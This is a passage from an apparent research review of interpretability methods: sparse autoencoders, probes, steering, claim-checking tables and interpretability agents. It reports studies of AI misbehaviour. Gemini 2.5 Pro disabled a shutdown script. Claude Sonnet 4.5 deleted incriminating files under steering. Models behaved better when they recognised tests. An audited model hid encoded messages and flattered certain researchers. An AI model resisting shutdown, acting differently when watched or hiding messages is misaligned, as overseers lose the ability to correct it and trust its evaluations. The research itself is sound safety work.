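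Labels can also overfit the strongest examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores when the test uses only random passages, although SAE features still beat the alternatives. Sometimes the label is wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that a feature automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified Italian places almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989.

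### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the kind of randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

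In many settings, features from the randomised models had label scores similar to those from the trained models, especially at larger sizes. The control scored near chance. A likely reason for the similarity is that even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors, as long as the word's embedding stays the same. One SAE, trained on an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, had a feature active on the word "papers". Such a feature is easy to describe even though the model hasn't learned anything.

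This result undermines the use of average label scores as evidence that an SAE has found learned computations. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that SAEs fail to find them in trained models. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but not in randomised ones, and some features in the trained models were active on many different tokens and still easy to describe. The test also doesn't cover interventions, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to change.

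Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline froze the feature directions at random values. Another froze a random encoder, so chance largely determined what activated each feature. The third, called "soft-frozen", trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

The editing score in the table measures whether swapping feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language spoken there as French. The two columns come from different SAE designs, both with about 160 active features.

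| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and report label scores of 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. But the close matches on reconstruction and editing come from the soft-frozen baseline, which isn't very random because each feature has plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Reconstruction and editing were clearly worse when the directions were fully fixed.

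The probing result is harder to dismiss. When probes used only the single best feature for each concept, an SAE with fixed random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to test SAE benchmarks. It compares 35 trained SAEs with three deliberately degraded ones and with an oracle that returns the true features. A benchmark that doesn't score the oracle above the degraded SAEs can't be measuring whether an SAE found the right features.

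### Are the features the model's own units?

Synthetic data also allows a direct test, because the researcher knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two-thirds of the variance.

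In the next test, some features were much rarer than others, as in real text. All four dictionary designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary has found the feature for a rare behaviour such as deception. The synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

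Researchers don't have a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, but they can train the same SAE twice from different random starting points and compare the results. Barez and colleagues report that the two dictionaries often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to recur more than rare ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can function well without reproducing the same features. If two different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, researchers can't identify the model's own units from the activations alone.

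The penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and another, perpendicular to it, for the word "short". Both are present at strength 1 whenever "short" occurs. An SAE with a feature for each direction incurs a penalty of $1+1=2$ on this word. A single "short" feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation just as well at strength $\sqrt2$, with a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short".

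In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on inputs that a more specific feature covers. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a feature for harmful requests might miss requests about poisons if a poison feature has absorbed them. To check for absorption, Barez and colleagues describe looking for inputs where a probe for the general concept responds strongly but the feature doesn't. Larger dictionaries can also split features. A "bank" feature may become one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is useful, or several that detect the word in any context, which is less useful.

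SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activation. The fully trained SAE in the table above left 15% of the variance unexplained, and the model may depend on something in that remainder. The error nodes in attribution graphs come from the same kind of remainder.

Better designs have helped less than their reconstruction scores suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released over two years and found a slight improvement in probing that wasn't statistically significant. Joshi and colleagues instead change the training data. Their sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under stated assumptions, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

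Other researchers change the model itself. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a transformer in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Its neurons had an average label score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain the difference. These scores have the limits described above, and a feature found in a model trained this way may not exist in the models people already use.

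### Detecting a known concept

If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of these features should need less data and be less affected by misleading data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations.

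With so many methods, one will look best on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose a method for each task, then recorded its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them didn't help when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was made rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when training labels were wrong, and they did worse on inputs unlike the training data.

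In one of those failures, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The feature had apparently captured the English words more than the concept.

The choice of baseline could have changed the overall conclusion. SAE probes that used only the last token won on 2.2% of the datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole prompt, through learned weights over tokens.

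*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on two Gemma-2 models. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic labels of published SAEs, and used 144 training examples per concept. Some negative test examples used related words in a different sense.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
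| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The benchmark's concepts came from the SAE features' own labels, yet those features detected them poorly. Using the training examples to choose features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from bad labels rather than missing features. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection test provides little evidence about what the model represents.

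A probe outperforming a dictionary isn't evidence that the dictionary is wrong. The probe learns from labelled examples of the concept in question, while the SAE learned its features without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true units might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Steering with features

For the steering scores, Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a reply that is full of the concept but irrelevant to the instruction scores 0. SAE features steered worse than the difference between averages and far worse than prompting, but better than probes. The features that were better at detection were no better at steering.

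Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the automatic labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Bhalla and colleagues, whose logit-lens edits worked better than their SAE edits, also suspect labelling errors.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features from human data. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags by how often each feature was active in the tagged posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches in each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each match. Features from several forums then steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

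The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark's concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues say they chose it separately for each concept. The experiment still gives good evidence that some SAE features control the concepts in their labels, because steering came close to prompting when the judge rated only the presence of the concept.

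### Suggesting concepts that nobody had listed

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that the negative results concern tasks such as detection and steering, in which the researcher supplies the concept. In discovery, the researcher is looking for concepts that aren't known in advance. For example, an auditor might want to know which unforeseen properties of job applications bias a model's decisions. An SAE lets the auditor start searching for these properties without labels, which a probe would require.

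Kantamneni and colleagues report two such discoveries. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the feature that best separated the two was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature was active on many ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical". Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the original labels.

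They later made the same discoveries with ordinary logistic regression, in one case by running the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text to see where it responded. They count this against SAEs. I would give SAEs more credit because the discoveries came from them first, and a problem is easier to find once someone has described it. They acknowledge that SAEs have advantages here, since existing tools already label the features and an SAE can separate influences that a probe would combine into one direction.

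Several weaknesses matter less when the aim is discovery. If two SAEs trained from different starting points contain different features, the researcher has more ideas to test. A wrong label wastes only some time, provided somebody checks it. Chance findings are a bigger concern. If one in 1,000 irrelevant features would pass the threshold, a search through 131,072 features produces about 131 false leads, so the researcher needs fresh data to confirm any lead.

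A fair test of SAEs as a discovery tool would compare them with other sources of ideas, such as a language model that reads the same texts and suggests what distinguishes them. SAEs might not do better, since access to an SAE didn't help in the prompt-editing experiments described earlier.

Those who defend wider use reply that better labels would also improve work on known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for production, where they regard it as a form of controlled damage to the model, but they value it as a causal check on what a feature means. A result from the grammar dataset also supports wider use. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a classifier on the single feature and logistic regression on the raw activations, both with the original labels. The single-feature classifier was more accurate on the sentences with wrong labels, probably because one feature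 leaves less room to fit the errors. This is only one dataset, and SAE probes showed no such advantage when the researchers flipped labels at random across all 113 datasets.

Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for open-ended discovery and supervised methods for known concepts, and list three checks for any feature found through discovery. Suppose a feature labeled "requests about poisons" is often active just before a model refuses. A researcher can remove the feature and see whether the model refuses fewer such requests, activate it on harmless requests and see whether refusals rise, and check that answers to requests on other topics stay the same. If removing the feature changes nothing, the label may be wrong, or a more specific feature may have absorbed part of the concept.

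## Choosing a method, and how often published claims outrun it

Neel Nanda and colleagues admit in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards fancy techniques. A researcher who starts with a favourite technique will answer whatever question that technique can answer. Starting with the claim to be tested makes it easier to notice when a simpler method would do, or when no available method could settle it.

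### From a claim to a conclusion

The same team's investigation of shutdown is a good example because it needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal. A message warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The steps for a case like this are:

1. Write the claim as a full sentence, such as "Gemini disables the script because it wants to keep running".
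2. Name the estimand. Here it could be the rate at which Gemini disables the script when the instructions leave no doubt about which task comes first.
3. List rival explanations. Gemini may be confused, since it can't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown.
4. Pick the cheapest method whose result would differ between the explanations. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion, and then edited the prompt. A probe for thoughts about shutdown would have cost more and settled less, because a confused model may also represent the shutdown.
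5. Add a control. An extra sentence of similar length that leaves the priority unclear would show whether any added text has the same effect.
6. Word the conclusion to match the result.

When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The team concludes that it "was simply confused". The result supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that Gemini resisted shutdown in this setting only when the priorities were unclear. A model with a mild preference for staying on, too weak to override a clear instruction, would have behaved the same way. A researcher could rule that out by setting up a similar conflict between two tasks unrelated to shutdown.

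Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist with several of the same steps. It also includes questions about what the researcher varied to test robustness, such as prompt templates, random seeds or ablation methods, and where the conclusion stops applying.

The permitted claims in this table apply only if the controls succeeded, and only to the model and kinds of input tested.

| Question | Suitable method | Required control | Strongest permitted claim |
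|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave? | Run it on prompts from a stated source | Fresh prompts; a second grader for unclear replies | "It declines 80% of requests of this kind" |
| What in the prompt caused the behaviour? | Edit the prompt and rerun | Irrelevant edits of similar size; several wordings | "This edit changes the behaviour on these prompts" |
| Is a property decodable? | Linear probe | Most common label; control labels; a random network; whole datasets left out of training | "A linear classifier can recover the property from this layer" |
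| Which concepts has nobody thought of? | Logit lens, activation readers, sparse dictionaries | Fresh data and a separate test for each lead | "This hypothesis is worth testing" |
| Does the model use the property? | Replace or remove it in the activations | Random and unrelated directions of the same size; a check for other damage | "Altering this direction changes the behaviour as predicted" |
| Can we control the behaviour? | Prompting first, then fine-tuning or steering | The same controls, plus tests of unrelated abilities | "This method produces the behaviour, at this cost" |
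| Which components matter? | Attribution for a shortlist, then patching | Noising and denoising; groups as well as single components | "Replacing this output has this effect on these prompt pairs" |
| What algorithm does the model run? | Interchange interventions | Rival algorithms; an untrained network; new inputs | "This algorithm predicts the results better than the rivals tested" |
| Would this one output have been different? | Rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced | The original sampling noise | "On this prompt, this replacement would have changed the output" |
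| Will a monitor catch new cases? | A probe or a language-model judge | Misses at a fixed false-alarm rate, for each kind of traffic; attempts at evasion | "It catches this share of these kinds of case" |

For the last row, a commenter on Google DeepMind's post offers a rule of thumb: use a language model for most classification, and a probe when cost matters or when nobody can trust the model's own output, as with deception.

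### Does a model behave better because it recognises a test?

A study often has to work through several rows of the table. Safety testers have a pressing reason to do this when they examine the claim that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. If the claim is true, the model's test results make it look safer than it will be in use.

The estimand is the difference in how often the model behaves badly on the same tasks with and without recognising that it is being tested. Nobody knows how to remove only that recognition, so every experiment approximates this difference. Better behaviour on tests may also have other explanations. Training may have improved the model's behaviour everywhere. Test-like wording may make the model cautious even if it doesn't recognise a test. Or the effect may come from writing "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, in which case a model that noticed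 the test silently would behave no better.

#### Editing the prompt

The easiest experiment is to tell the model whether it is being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They used a version of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained to put § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, but not to mention tests in its written reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, § appeared in 5.0% of answers. The rate rose to 94.3% when they added a statement that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when they added a statement that it was not.

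The prompt's wording made a large difference. On exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, the symbol appeared 99.7% of the time. That fell to 0.1% when the model was told that this was not an evaluation, but only to 98.3% when it was told that the interaction was deployment. People can test a deployed model, so the second statement doesn't rule out a test. A researcher who had tried only the deployment wording would have concluded that the prompt hardly matters.

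These numbers describe a symbol, and the model had learned a rule about when to use it. The added statement may have triggered that rule without changing what the model would have recognised by itself. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

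After this step, a researcher can say that telling the model about a test changes its responses, but not whether the model detects tests that nobody mentions.

#### Training a probe

To study whether models recognize that they are being tested, researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary user prompts. But benchmark prompts tend to look alike, so a probe may be detecting their format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, using Llama-3.1-8B. A standard probe labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests. A language model then rewrote real user requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and the probe labelled 94.5% of those as tests too. When test items were written as conversation, it labelled none of them as tests.

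Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. The probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test item, but those conversational items were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset. An opening line gives little sign that anyone is running a test, so the perfect score suggests that the probe had learned to recognise the dataset. A fairer test would use a conversational benchmark absent from the probe's training data.

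Other researchers skip the labelled dataset and get a direction by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as one that announces an evaluation and one that doesn't. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reversed a published finding about whether test recognition grows with model size just by changing the prompts. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of the published scores. Researchers should therefore try many prompt pairs and check which way the direction points on new data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) plots each AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a direction that ranks tests below ordinary prompts looks as good as one that ranks them correctly.

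Donnelly and colleagues took each prompt's label from the § symbol and used these labels to test detectors built on the original Qwen model. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. An activation oracle reached 0.632, and the Jacobian lens, a logit lens that accounts for the average effect of later layers, reached 0.717. Even these figures are probably too high, because each is the best of many readouts on the same benchmarks. The symbol also followed exam-like cues much more closely than signs that a request was checking for bad intent, so the results may not carry over to safety tests.

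One of the directions did slightly worse than chance as a detector, with a median of 0.485. But steering along it raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can evidently work well for steering even if it detects poorly, so a failed probe doesn't justify skipping the intervention.

A successful probe shows only that a linear classifier can separate these tests from these ordinary prompts. Without the format control, the classifier may be separating them by format, so we can't claim that it detects tests.

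#### Suppressing the direction

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a more direct experiment. It used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, and in over 80% it said the scenario looked like a test.

The researchers chose 14 directions that might support this recognition. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI undergoing testing and one describing an AI in conversation. They steered the model away from each direction at every token. All 14 interventions reduced how often the model remarked on tests. Some also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, while steering with ten random features led to no misbehaviour.

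The random features make it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features, but the four prompt-based directions varied in length, so the control is weaker for them. The 8–9% is also the highest result among 14 directions, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to maximise the effects while keeping the text coherent. Google DeepMind's post accepts tuning the steering until it suppresses recognition, but warns that tuning it to raise misbehaviour would spoil the measurement. Fixing the direction and strength in advance and using fresh scenarios would give a fairer estimate.

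Anthropic considers two other explanations. A direction might represent ethical behaviour as well as test recognition, although none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad conduct. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when models misbehave on such scenarios without steering. Using random features as a control doesn't rule out either explanation. Better controls would be a direction for caution in settings unrelated to testing, and a reasoning exam under the same steering.

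The researchers also checked whether the features matter without steering. From 1,000 responses by an earlier version of the model, they examined those that didn't mention a test. Four of the features predicted which of these responses were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. If the features play a part in ordinary runs, they explain little of the variation between those runs.

At this point a researcher can claim that suppressing certain directions associated with tests and fiction makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in these scenarios. Google DeepMind goes further, describing the model as "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". The experiment didn't test for intention, and Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

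The experiment also doesn't show how much of the good behaviour depends on recognition. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Anthropic interprets this as real improvement, but incomplete suppression would give the same result.

#### Trying new prompts

On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the same kind of steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. On a test about financial crimes, it stayed at zero. These samples are small. A model that misbehaves 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour on 50 prompts. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing several of the directions increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model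 mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and didn't start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

Results for later models also seem to depend on which behaviour is measured. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

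A change in prompt format alone can weaken an intervention. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that sometimes tried to use buttons or search boxes that didn't exist. A probe predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything, and steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of them while spoiling 7% of valid actions. About 326 in every 1,000 actions in the paper's data were errors, so steering would correct about 277 of them and introduce about 47 new ones. But the steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions.

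The evidence supports the claim that recognising tests probably contributes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in some of the scenarios tested. It doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because all of the new prompts were also tests, and steering a model away from recognising a test may not put it in the state it would be in with a real user.

### How often the wording goes too far

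Overstatement of this kind seems to be common. In a pilot survey, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the causal rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording implies. They put words such as "correlates with" on the lowest rung, "causally affects" on the second, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" on the top one. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording that implied a higher rung than their method's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%.

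Of these claims, 76 were one rung too high. Typically, a paper had patched or ablated some components and claimed to have found "the circuit", which implies that there is no other. The other 23 were two rungs too high, often because a paper had trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" the property. Papers on circuit discovery overclaimed at an average rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied work. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space doesn't explain the pattern.

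The total depends on how literally one reads conventional phrases. "The circuit" may only mean the circuit that the paper describes. When Joshi and colleagues excused the 12 claims whose only fault was a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also classify "encodes" inconsistently. The survey's codebook puts it on the top rung, but their checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probing paper can make without overstating its results. The codebook also counts "necessary" as an overstatement after any ablation, which is too strict for the noising experiments described earlier.

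Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims, while people defined the rungs, reviewed worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those 43, 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated every claim from fixed instructions. They judged between 34.4% and 65.6% of the claims overstated, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 41.9% overstated in this second round.

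Agreement on the wording was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.56, just below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. Agreement on the methods was higher, at 0.66. The models were trained on overlapping text, so they may make the same mistakes. "About half" is therefore a rough figure for these papers, and a weak estimate for the field because the papers weren't a random sample.

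The survey measured wording, and a paper with overstated wording can still have correct results. One paper in the sample described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which the codebook counts as too strong, yet several groups have replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy. They also ignored hedges and later qualifications when rating claims, because they were concerned with what someone who reads only the strong sentence might conclude. This matters when that person is deciding whether a model is safe to release.

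### Judging methods by what they achieve

Nanda and colleagues care more about whether a method helps with a task than about what a representation really means. Their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer nearly all of a network. They recommend starting from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and choosing a proxy task measurable today, such as suppressing that behaviour in one current model. Success on a good proxy task should make a researcher more confident of progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first, including prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering, and develop new methods only if those fail.

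The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. They spent much of 2024 working on them, and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. They could lower the reconstruction error but couldn't tell what a lower error was good for. They learned more by testing whether probes built on the autoencoders' features worked better on unfamiliar data. The probes mostly didn't, as in the probing experiments described earlier.

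They also cite the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a case where a simple steering vector from one pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders. But Anthropic didn't give the two kinds of steering direction equal lengths, so the comparison is not entirely clean. In the longer audits, a sparse-autoencoder feature was also one of the two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

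Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. Two internal explanations may both lead to success on the proxy while only one does so on the goal, so the researcher still has to rule out the other. Google DeepMind's own post gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, makes the same objection, that a proxy drifts away from its goal as people optimise for it.

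The reply is right, but a proof of identifiability doesn't remove the need for new tests. Such proofs assume, for example, that the concepts vary independently in the data, and researchers have to check that this holds wherever the method will be used. The required precision also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary still separates the classes. Steering requires separating the dimensions for one concept from those for others, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying each individual element.

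A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to its focus on near-term payoffs, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The post leaves room for curiosity, but recommends that researchers limit the time they spend exploring and then test the insight on an objective task. For test recognition, one such task would be to settle on a method of suppressing it in other models, then apply that method unchanged to Donnelly and colleagues' version of Qwen. The § symbol in that model could give a separate measure of whether recognition has fallen.

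## How AI agents select and use interpretability tools

Researchers now give some interpretability work to agents, which are language models that plan, run and interpret experiments on another model's internals. An agent can make a validity error, meaning it draws a conclusion that its method couldn't support even if every number were correct. But an agent rarely has a free choice of method, because the people who build it choose its tools, their settings and the wording of its task. These choices can rule out a valid answer before the first experiment.

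### Choices that come before the first experiment

An agent's tools limit what it can find out. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B. The agents could write texts and see which features became active, but they had no tool for steering the model, even though steering made up a third of the score. The best agent's features were close to expert-chosen ones at separating texts about the concept from other texts (92.91 against 98.92), but far behind on steering (31.47 against 57.75). Tan and colleagues conclude that agents "lag in causal validation", but the agents had no way to do it, and some of the expert features came from public collections of features that people had already picked for steering.

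A tool's default settings can also limit what an agent finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a sparse-autoencoder tool with no adjustable settings. It always returns features from layer 50 on the same 50 general prompts, after a language model filters out those it classifies as low-level or syntactic. One of the models investigated gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. If none of the 50 prompts comes from such a researcher, the features may never reveal this, and the agent can't request features for a better prompt. None of the tools that read or alter activations helped with this behaviour. Another model hides encoded messages in its output, and the filter might remove the most useful evidence of that.

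Some systems compute all the evidence in advance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent that chooses its own experiments with a one-shot system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives the output of every tool and describes each component in a single pass. The one-shot system's patching results come from ten counterfactual prompts drawn at random from the task's dataset. If a random pair of prompts differs in several ways, patching can't show which difference a component responds to, and the one-shot system can't rerun patching on a pair that differs in only one.

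An agent's instructions can also determine which method it uses. The interpretability company Goodfire gave its agent code for loading a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, the agent found a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had also reported. The request was sensible for open-ended discovery but would have been a poor way to find out what the model uses, because it commits the agent to the autoencoder's features before anyone has stated a claim to test.

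Within these limits, the agent plans its own experiments and may leave out the decisive one. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) refines its hypotheses about what activates a feature by testing them on matched pairs of prompts, but causal interventions are optional. Without an intervention, the agent can learn when a feature is active but not how the feature affects the output.

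### HyVE: a workflow that requires an intervention

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, make the intervention compulsory. Their agent, HyVE, receives a circuit that somebody has already located and works out what each component does. It goes through the components one at a time:

1. Observe: record the component's activations and attention patterns, without altering anything.
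2. Hypothesise: propose a role that fits the observations.
3. Validate: design an intervention, write and run the code, and decide whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis.

If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. Finally, it gives each component one of five role labels and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

One of the test models reads a sequence of letters and outputs the fraction so far that are "x". HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, observed that the first MLP's output for "x" was far from its outputs for other letters, which were close together. It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x", and tested this by swapping the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another letter. The swap produced 97% of the expected change in one direction and 99% in the other. This is a good test because the hypothesis predicts both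 results.

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 163 components from 84 small transformers in InterpBench. They could work out each component's role from the program its network was trained to follow. They left out the indirect-object circuit because an agent might remember the published answer.

| Model running HyVE | Roles correct | Tasks correct | Code that ran without error | Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) |
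|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role scores should be compared with a baseline of 64%. In this benchmark, MLPs have only three of the five roles and attention heads have the other two. Labelling every MLP a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163 components. Qwen's role score was barely above this baseline, and its written descriptions of the components scored only 0.25 out of 1. The best descriptions, from Gemini, scored 0.59.

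An agent can also get the task right without understanding the circuit, because it sees five examples of inputs and outputs. HyVE instructs the agent to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. The experiments still seemed to help, since removing the validation stage lowered task accuracy from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude.

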